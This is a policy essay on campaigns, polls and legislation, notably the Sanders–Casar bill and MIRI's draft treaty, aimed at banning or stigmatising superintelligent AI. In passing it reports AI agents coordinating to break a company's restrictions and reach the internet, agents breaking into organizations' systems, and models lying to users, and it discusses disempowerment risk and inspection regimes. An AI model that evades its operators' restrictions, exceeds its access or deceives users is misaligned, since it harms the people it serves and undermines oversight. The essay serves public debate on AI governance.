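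Both drafts let officials change the limits. The American secretary of AI would adjust the limit every year. The head of MIRI's proposed inspection body could change its limits at once in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the approval of both the United States and China. Adjustable limits are sensible regulation but make a poor taboo, since people are unlikely to be horrified when someone exceeds a number that officials keep revising. A limit on computation could still support a taboo on superintelligence, just as inspectors' counts of uranium support the taboo on nuclear bombs.

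Building a new data center would be the easiest violation to see. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to halt construction of new data centers until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. But data centers also store medical records and run online shops, and a halt on construction would still let companies train larger models in the ones they already have.

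### A limit on capabilities

A ban on dangerous capabilities is closer to what people fear, but it is hard to write. The sponsors' summary of 3 September defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing chatbots arguably fit that description. In the sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the threshold was exceeding human performance across *most* domains. A change of a few words could decide whether the bill banned products that millions of people use.

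Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, a criterion similar to MIRI's definition. No laboratory can safely test for this capability, because fully demonstrating it would mean disempowering humanity. Inspectors would have to infer it from lesser abilities, so the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions.

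These lesser abilities are easier to test, but some are already common. MIRI's draft cites evidence that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts, so a strict ban on AI that deceives people could cover much of the industry. The same knowledge of biology helps people design both weapons and vaccines. Casar hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

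Developers are normally the first to learn what a model can do, but they learn it only after training and can still miss a great deal. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that over 1,000 of its AI agents had reached the internet in July 2026 and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. Outside regulators would be unlikely to do better. The office also says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause development if their technology outpaced their safeguards. Those promises are capability limits too, but each company judges for itself when it has reached them.

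A capability limit still matters when training becomes more efficient, since a system that can design a plague is just as dangerous if it was cheap to make. But more efficient training means more people can break the limit. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a stolen copy could be useful to someone who could never have built the original.

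Barnett also doubts that a violation can be undone. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and developers routinely make many copies during training. A government might delete a dangerous model and still have no way to prove it to a rival. The American bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but if Barnett is right, that may not reassure anyone. A prohibition would then have to apply before training starts, when nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do.

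### A limit on aims

According to MIRI's draft, many AI laboratories openly say they want to build AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. A norm against that aim would be the simplest to explain, and ordinary people could spot a violation by reading a company's website. It would catch almost no harmless work, because a hospital training a model to read X-rays has no such aim. Progress in efficiency would not affect the norm. Stigma could also work with little help from governments, since engineers, investors and customers can refuse to deal with a company because of its declared purpose.

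A company could escape the stigma of pursuing superintelligence by saying it was building "scientific assistants" and continuing the same work. It would have better cover than the Soviet biological weapons program had, because its research would look respectable even to its own staff. A prohibition on aims also would not stop a company from producing superintelligence by accident.

MIRI's draft avoids the problem of proving intent by having members assume that anyone who develops AI above the limits without authorization aims to create superintelligence. Inspectors then need to prove only that somebody used too many chips. The biological weapons convention has no such rule. But the assumption would sometimes be false, and a company that exceeded the limit while training a harmless translation system would share the stigma of one trying to build superintelligence.

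President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" less useful to campaigners. Roll Call reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If Americans come to use the term for every chatbot, a condemnation of superintelligence will sound either absurdly broad or too vague to matter.

### The temptation to build

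Human cloning never attracted much money, and the canceled American laser program was worth only $275 million in total. AI companies, by contrast, already have hundreds of millions of users and are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in new AI, according to Sanders and Casar's press release. Governments are also tempted to pursue advanced AI, which some officials expect to decide which country dominates the next century.

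The leaders of these companies do not deny the danger. MIRI's draft quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. In Katja Grace's game, with her invented numbers, a risk in that range isn't enough to stop either player from building. A player who trusts the other to hold back still expects to gain 7 units by building if the chance of destruction is 10 percent, and 4 units if it is 25 percent. Stigma would have to outweigh that gain to deter the player.

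But Grace's game assumes that the destruction of everything is no worse for a player than losing to a rival, and most people would disagree. With the other numbers unchanged, a player facing a 10 percent risk prefers to hold back if the other player does too and extinction is more than eight times as bad as losing. At a 25 percent risk, the threshold falls to about 2.6 times as bad. So the companies' behavior doesn't prove that their leaders would reject a trustworthy agreement. According to MIRI's draft, Elon Musk, whose company xAI is one of the competitors, has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. He may be sincere, but he also has an interest in saying this because it justifies his competing.

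### Who could see a violation

Large data centers are hard to hide, since satellite images, electricity supplies and sales records can help locate them. Barnett reports that relatively few of them hold most of the world's AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make virtually all the best chips.

It is much harder to see what happens inside a data center. Methods for telling whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions are still mostly prototypes, and they would have to withstand sabotage by a government. MIRI's draft would therefore station inspectors beside the chips at first. Barnett also worries about smuggled chips and military data centers that no government wants foreigners to enter. Each country would have to prove that it had no hidden chips, which is much harder than showing inspectors the ones it admits to having. But the United States and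 the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties of the 1990s, so mutual suspicion alone doesn't make such inspections impossible.

Forbidden training would therefore be harder to hide than work on biological weapons, but easier to hide than a nuclear test.

### What one violation would do

The ban on nuclear testing survived India's and Pakistan's tests, and the norm against gene-edited babies has so far survived He Jiankui's violation of it. MIRI's draft assumes that a ban on superintelligence would not survive one violation, and says that nobody can be allowed to build it even once. Nobody would be left to punish the violator if the pessimists are right, and the violator might become too powerful to punish if the optimists are. Either outcome would damage the norm more than any past violation damaged the other prohibitions.

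The best reason to draw the line well short of superintelligence, even if that seems too cautious, is that the norm could then survive being broken. A company that trained a model slightly above the limit would probably not have made anything catastrophic, and others could still fine it, shun it and repair the rule. But a limit this low also means condemning people for work that, by itself, has probably hurt nobody, and a taboo on such work would be hard to sustain.

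Few organizations could break the rule today, but more could soon. In a draft, MIRI roughly estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Open-weight models shorten the gap, because a newcomer can start from a finished model. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The six-month estimate supports their point about timing, but it also gives them a reason to seek the agreement, which the bill would also require the government to do.

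### Whether governments are running out of time

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. He lists 15 ways this could happen and sorts them by how easy they would be to reverse. Governments could rebuild their willingness to enforce a rule, or reduce AI companies' political influence. It would be harder to recover chips that had spread around the world, and almost impossible to make researchers forget a more efficient method or to recall a dangerous model after its release.

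Some of these developments make others worse. More efficient training makes each unaccounted-for chip more useful. AI that can do AI research would make restrictions on human researchers much less effective. Meanwhile, businesses and armies come to depend on AI, and investors invest on the assumption that it will keep improving.

Barnett proposes modest remedies, in which governments would track chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. None of this would stop AI development, and much of it would also help a government that only wanted to slow AI down or make it safer. His argument is weakest on timing. He admits there are no reliable signs of a point of no return and concludes that governments should act early, but the same uncertainty would have supported that advice five years ago and could support it five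 years from now. Even so, the trends he describes are real, and most run in the same direction.

Rapid gains in training efficiency are especially bad for a taboo, which usually takes longer to form than a law does to pass. The taboo against using nuclear weapons grew over decades in which the bomb remained expensive and rare. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a taboo that takes a generation to form could come long after almost anyone can develop the technology.

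### Whether AI is too far along

Sceptics think the comparison with cloning fails because banning cloning meant giving up almost nothing. AI is already profitable, and the same general system may write software, translate letters and help with medical research. Critics quoted by The Standard add that slowing American development could weaken the country's competitiveness. On this view, campaigners are trying to start a taboo at a stage that was already too late for other technologies.

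Advocates reply that sceptics have the wrong technology in mind, because the ban would apply to superintelligence. They argue that nobody's livelihood depends on superintelligence, since it doesn't exist, and that only a few very rich companies could build it soon. MIRI's draft would let everyone keep using the AI they have now, much as a government could ban a new kind of reactor and leave existing power stations open.

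The advocates are right about what they want to forbid, and their reply answers the common complaint that a ban would take away useful tools. Their reply is less convincing about the companies that would have to obey, because investors have already paid for data centers expecting better models. There is also no sharp break between permitted and prohibited products, since next year's model will improve something people use and may also be a step towards something they fear.

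This makes it hard for advocates to decide where to put the limit. If it is high enough to spare today's products, they can truthfully say that nobody depends on what it forbids. But MIRI's researchers chose a lower limit because they don't know how much training produces a dangerous system. Two models that anyone could download in 2025 exceeded that limit.

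## Attempts to stigmatize frontier AI development, 2023 to 2026

No one has settled where the limit should be, but since March 2023 campaigners have tried to make building ever more capable AI systems disreputable, through open letters, public resignations and, most recently, elections. But many of the people who joined in only want companies to work more slowly, and a person can want that while still admiring the work. By contrast, hardly anyone wants the cloning of babies merely slowed rather than stopped.

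### The pause letter

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. According to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*, the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI.

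The letter attracted enormous press coverage, but no leading company agreed to pause. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter. Musk, the most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing, and investors went on to give it billions of dollars. This suggests the letter attached no stigma to building such systems, since Musk should have been among the first to feel it.

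In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three continued to develop the technology, and evidently saw no contradiction between doing so and admitting that it might kill everyone.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's next major statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, condemned a particular goal. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". These conditions closely resemble those that scientists set for gene-edited babies in 2015, which were safety and broad societal consensus. The statement therefore has the same weakness, since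 a company could one day claim to have met the first condition and argue about the second.

The signatories were unusually varied. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. In its AI Safety Newsletter, the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 71,000 people eventually signed.

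The institute wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. This is a sensible way to start a stigma, because people who privately dislike a project are more likely to say so, or to turn down a job on it, if they know others dislike it too. But most of the famous signatories were never going to train a model, so their signatures did not directly hinder the companies. By contrast, the 2024 warning about mirror life came partly from scientists who had wanted to make it themselves.

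Some politicians took up the idea. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, from early 2026, the British peer Lord Hunt urged Britain to lead the way to an international agreement, as it had led in regulating in vitro fertilization. He added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would favor a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

### Asking for a slower pace

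In July 2026 the companies' own employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his co-founders. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

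Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the letter but stressed that it was "not a call to change the pace of development now". The signatories wanted an "option to buy time", and stated their purpose, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026), as "To realize AI's potential". People who write this way think the work is valuable and fear they may do it badly.

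Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that AI companies were coming to agree that they might soon have to slow down, but none felt able to do so alone. If they mean it, they are like the players in Katja Grace's game who prefer to hold back as long as the others do. Inspectors who could confirm that rivals had stopped would help such companies more than stigma would.

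Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, made a similar case. Newsweek's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* summarizes it as a warning that AI models are outpacing safety measures and a plan for developing AI responsibly. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

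| Date | Proposal | What it asks for | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | No training above the level of GPT-4 | Stops for at least six months |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | A prohibition on superintelligence | Stops until experts and the public agree |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for slowing down later | Continues for now |
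| September 2026 | Amodei's essay | Outside evaluators and a coordinated pace | Continues, perhaps more slowly |
| September 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in other advanced AI | Stops permanently for superintelligence |

The requests for a slower pace may still help people who want a ban. Senator Sanders, for example, cites AI developers' own warnings as a reason for Congress to act. But the requests also give companies a respectable position. An executive who asks for international coordination while continuing to build can look more responsible than his rivals, which is nearly the opposite of being stigmatized.

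### The people who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. According to Common Dreams, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with him. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, another former DeepMind scientist, said he had turned down offers from other AI companies because they were concentrating power.

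Schwarz is the clearest example of stigma affecting recruitment, since he has the skills these companies want and refuses to work for any of them. But he said he objected to the companies' power, so he might not object to a less powerful organization building the same thing.

Other researchers endorsed Coxon's warning and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, although he considers the risk from current models low. He has a coherent reason to stay, because his job is to reduce the risk of such a catastrophe. AI companies are harder to stigmatize than most builders of dangerous things because a company that employs people to prevent a disaster can offer worried recruits a good reason to join.

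Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November. According to VOA, he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are, and called on researchers to leave the "default path". He did not call for a ban, but Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, demanded one when she reposted his essay.

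### Recruits, investors and churches

Young people, the companies' future recruits, have become more hostile to AI. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who at least somewhat trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent in a year, with an especially steep drop among adults under 30. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* mentions audiences booing graduation speakers for bringing up AI.

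People who work in AI seem least affected by attempts to stigmatize it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that 52 percent of people who work in AI supported developing it without restrictions. That was the highest figure for any group in the report, though a sample of that size must include few AI workers. A company can recruit from the people who like its work, so disapproval among everyone else may not leave it short of engineers.

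Investors show even less reluctance. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reported that OpenAI had postponed its plans to sell shares to the public, but a company may delay a sale for many reasons. No warning about superintelligence has produced a fall similar to Nvidia's in November, when it lost roughly $1 trillion in market value after its chief executive resigned over a personal scandal.

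Professional bodies have little power over frontier AI development, which mostly lacks the institutions that enforce a stigma in medicine. A doctor who implants a cloned embryo can lose her license, and most biologists need grants and journals. AI engineers generally don't need a license, and their employers can pay for research and keep the results to themselves.

Religious leaders signed the 2025 statement, as the Future of Life Institute emphasized when it launched the campaign. Their support could help turn a dispute about risk into a moral conviction, which a taboo requires. But they signed as individuals. A church telling its members not to work at AI companies, or selling its shares in them, would be much better evidence of stigma.

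### The case against condemning the work

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 for an international ban on superintelligence. He thinks that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people and that governments could enforce a ban because so few companies make the necessary chips.

A reply, also in Persuasion, disputes several assumptions behind this. It argues that intelligence is a subjective judgment, like beauty, so it makes no sense to ask when machines will exceed ours. It also denies that AI could improve itself without limit, because nearly every real process eventually levels off. Its best argument is that a ban would sacrifice AI's benefits. The same AI that could help somebody design a virus could help others make a vaccine against it, and perhaps one that works against all such viruses.

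The argument about measurement is a good criticism of bills that define superintelligence by comparison with human performance. It is a weaker response to concerns about danger, since an AI that can break into a power station is dangerous whether or not anyone can measure its intelligence. Self-improvement probably would level off, but it might do so only after people had lost control. The argument about vaccines is much harder to answer, because a taboo would require people to refuse such benefits without weighing them. Miotti would have to persuade them either that AI well short of superintelligence can provide most of the same benefits, or that the danger is too great to accept for any cure.

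The reply supports independent testing and approval of the more powerful systems, not unrestricted development. Its position is fairly close to that of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, objects for a different reason. He refused to sign the 2023 letter, saying he disagreed with its premise, and he still thinks large language models (the kind of AI behind today's chatbots) won't lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, stigmatizing the companies that build them would do little to prevent superintelligence, which would have to come from some other method. But his view is a forecast, and someone who finds it plausible might still want a prohibition in case he is wrong.

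### Whether the break-ins were warning shots

In 2026, AI agents from several leading companies broke into the systems of real organizations, including private companies and government agencies. The break-ins fit the definition of a warning shot because they showed people what such agents could do but fell far short of a catastrophe. If a taboo forms only after a disaster, the break-ins should at least have begun to change people's minds.

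Public opinion was already hostile to AI before the July break-in that alarmed Congress. Fox News polled voters on the pace of AI in December 2025, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a survey by *The Economist* and YouGov two months before the break-in. The best comparison from after the break-in is an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News asked specifically about slowing or stopping AI development in *Will AI harm humans?*

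| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September–5 October 2025 | Bryson Gillette, 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% said never, or only after confirming it is safe and controllable; 30% said never |
| December 2025 | Fox News, 1,001 registered voters | Careful or fast development? | About 80% preferred careful |
| March 2026 | Quinnipiac, US adults | More good or harm in your daily life? | 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year |
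| May 2026 | Economist/YouGov, US adults | Pace of development? | 71% said too fast |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% in favor, 25% against |
| 16–18 September 2026 | CBS/YouGov, 2,051 adults | Slow down or stop? | Most wanted to slow down, very few to stop |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC, US adults | Pace of development? | 64% said too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

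The questions in the table are paraphrases. The figure on pace was lower in September than in May. The pollsters and probably the wording differed, so the drop doesn't show that people became calmer, but there is no sign of a surge in alarm either. The trend had started well before the summer. Quinnipiac (2026) found in March that 74 percent of adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69 percent the previous April.

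The September polls appear to conflict, probably because their questions were worded differently. Data for Progress asked about a temporary pause and a permanent ban together, so a respondent who wanted only the pause might still have said yes. CBS separated slowing down from stopping and found little support for stopping completely.

Few respondents reject the technology in the way a taboo requires. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 66 percent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 67 percent thought solving all the major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it, so many people must have agreed with both. The 30 percent who said nobody should ever develop it come closest to holding a taboo, and they answered before any of the break-ins.

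Company conduct changed more than opinion did. There had been some restraint before July. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because it could carry out cyberattacks, and US export controls later forced the company to suspend two models for several weeks. After the break-ins, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

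These pauses set the companies back, and they show that an incident can make a company stop for a while. But OpenAI released an earlier version of Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. An agent that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, so a company has commercial and legal reasons to fix it, apart from shame. Each company also decides for itself when to start again.

The law changed least. Before the summer, the federal government relied on export controls and voluntary reviews of new models. Afterwards, the leading companies signed an accord with the White House on internal and external reviews, but it too was voluntary. The most visible change was in what politicians would propose. In the spring, Democrats had rejected a proposal by Bernie Sanders because of competition with China, according to BeInCrypto. In September, he became the first prominent American politician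 to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The break-ins seem to have worked as warning shots for some companies and politicians, while most of the public didn't need one. Miotti (2026) evidently thinks governments have already had enough warning, since the summary of his article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* urges them to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

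People may also blame AI for things it did not do. In November a series of outages affected Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and the broadcaster CNN. The director of national intelligence said investigators had found no cyberattack, but Newsweek still described the outages as adding to fears about AI. Nuclear power similarly suffered from fear well beyond what its accidents justified.

### Opposition to data centers

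Hostility to data centers is more visible than hostility to superintelligence, but it mostly has other causes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area, while 21 percent supported them. It linked the opposition to energy costs and effects on the local community. Someone who objects to noise and higher electricity bills may not mind if the company builds in another state.

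Some politicians combine the two complaints. William Lawrence, who won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by campaigning on fears about data centers, called for a pause on both building them and developing AI models. Local opposition could slow AI even if none of the opponents cares about superintelligence, since large models need large data centers. Nuclear power became more expensive partly because its opponents delayed particular plants. But a local campaign succeeds if the company goes elsewhere, and that does not stigmatize AI development.

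### Washington and Beijing

President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. He describes AI as a race with China in which "you're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser" (McQue 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Beijing has rejected a slowdown too. A U.S. government that sees AI as a race treats American restraint as helping China, so campaigners have to persuade it that a race could end badly even for the winner.

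The two governments nevertheless agreed at a summit in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

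Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

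Even if both governments keep their word, their agreement limits only how they use AI. Nothing Bessent described would restrict how capable either country makes its AI, and he mentioned no inspections. The nuclear taboo has the same gap, since it has restrained leaders from using the weapons but has not stopped engineers from improving them. One difference is that an AI system might do harm before anybody decides to use it, as agents did during tests in 2026.

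Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that he expects deadly military mistakes to keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". This is the disaster view applied to armies. But he wants governments to work out the dangerous scenarios before such an error occurs.

### The dispute over a word

Nina Tannenwald argued that people had to put a weapon in a category of its own before they could stigmatize it. Campaigners have tried to do this with the word "superintelligence", which separates the systems they fear from the chatbots that people use at work. But AI companies were already using the word with pride. Miotti quotes Altman describing OpenAI as, above all, "a superintelligence research company".

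The White House has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump and Xi agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence". Trump has since called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said that "we have to cherish it". Bessent uses "SI" to mean ordinary AI, and so does VOA, which the US government funds, although Liao said "AI" in the interview VOA published. Xinhua also used "AI" in its account of the Shenzhen meeting, so the Chinese government has not fully accepted the change.

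If the new usage spreads, the campaigners' demand will become less clear, and pollsters will struggle to word questions about a ban. Campaigners could keep the two ideas apart by saying "artificial superintelligence", as Ansari does. Trump is unlikely to adopt that phrase, since he dislikes the word "artificial". But the stigma would still not be very secure, because it would depend on voters noticing one adjective.

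### The election and the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the result can't show how many people voted out of fear of superintelligence. An advocacy group's claim that 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who "support AI safety" is even less informative, because few people would say they oppose safety.

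In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither party. Most supporters of each party thought AI was developing too fast, though Democrats were considerably more likely to say so.

Sanders plans several AI bills for 2027 and still wants a ban on superintelligence. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported in September that progressives also wanted presidential candidates to take up the issue. Ansari has called for the party to put a ban and a pause at the top of its agenda. But it is uncertain whether moderate Democrats will support the Sanders–Casar bill, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

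Most of the other plans would regulate AI development without condemning it. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents, and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which wants to reduce the dangers without giving up American leadership. Its name suggests that most members don't regard the work as shameful. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own powers.

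Trump can veto any bill that passes, and said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even if they all voted to override, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. Sanders hopes to persuade Trump instead, and told McQue that the president "changes his mind every day".
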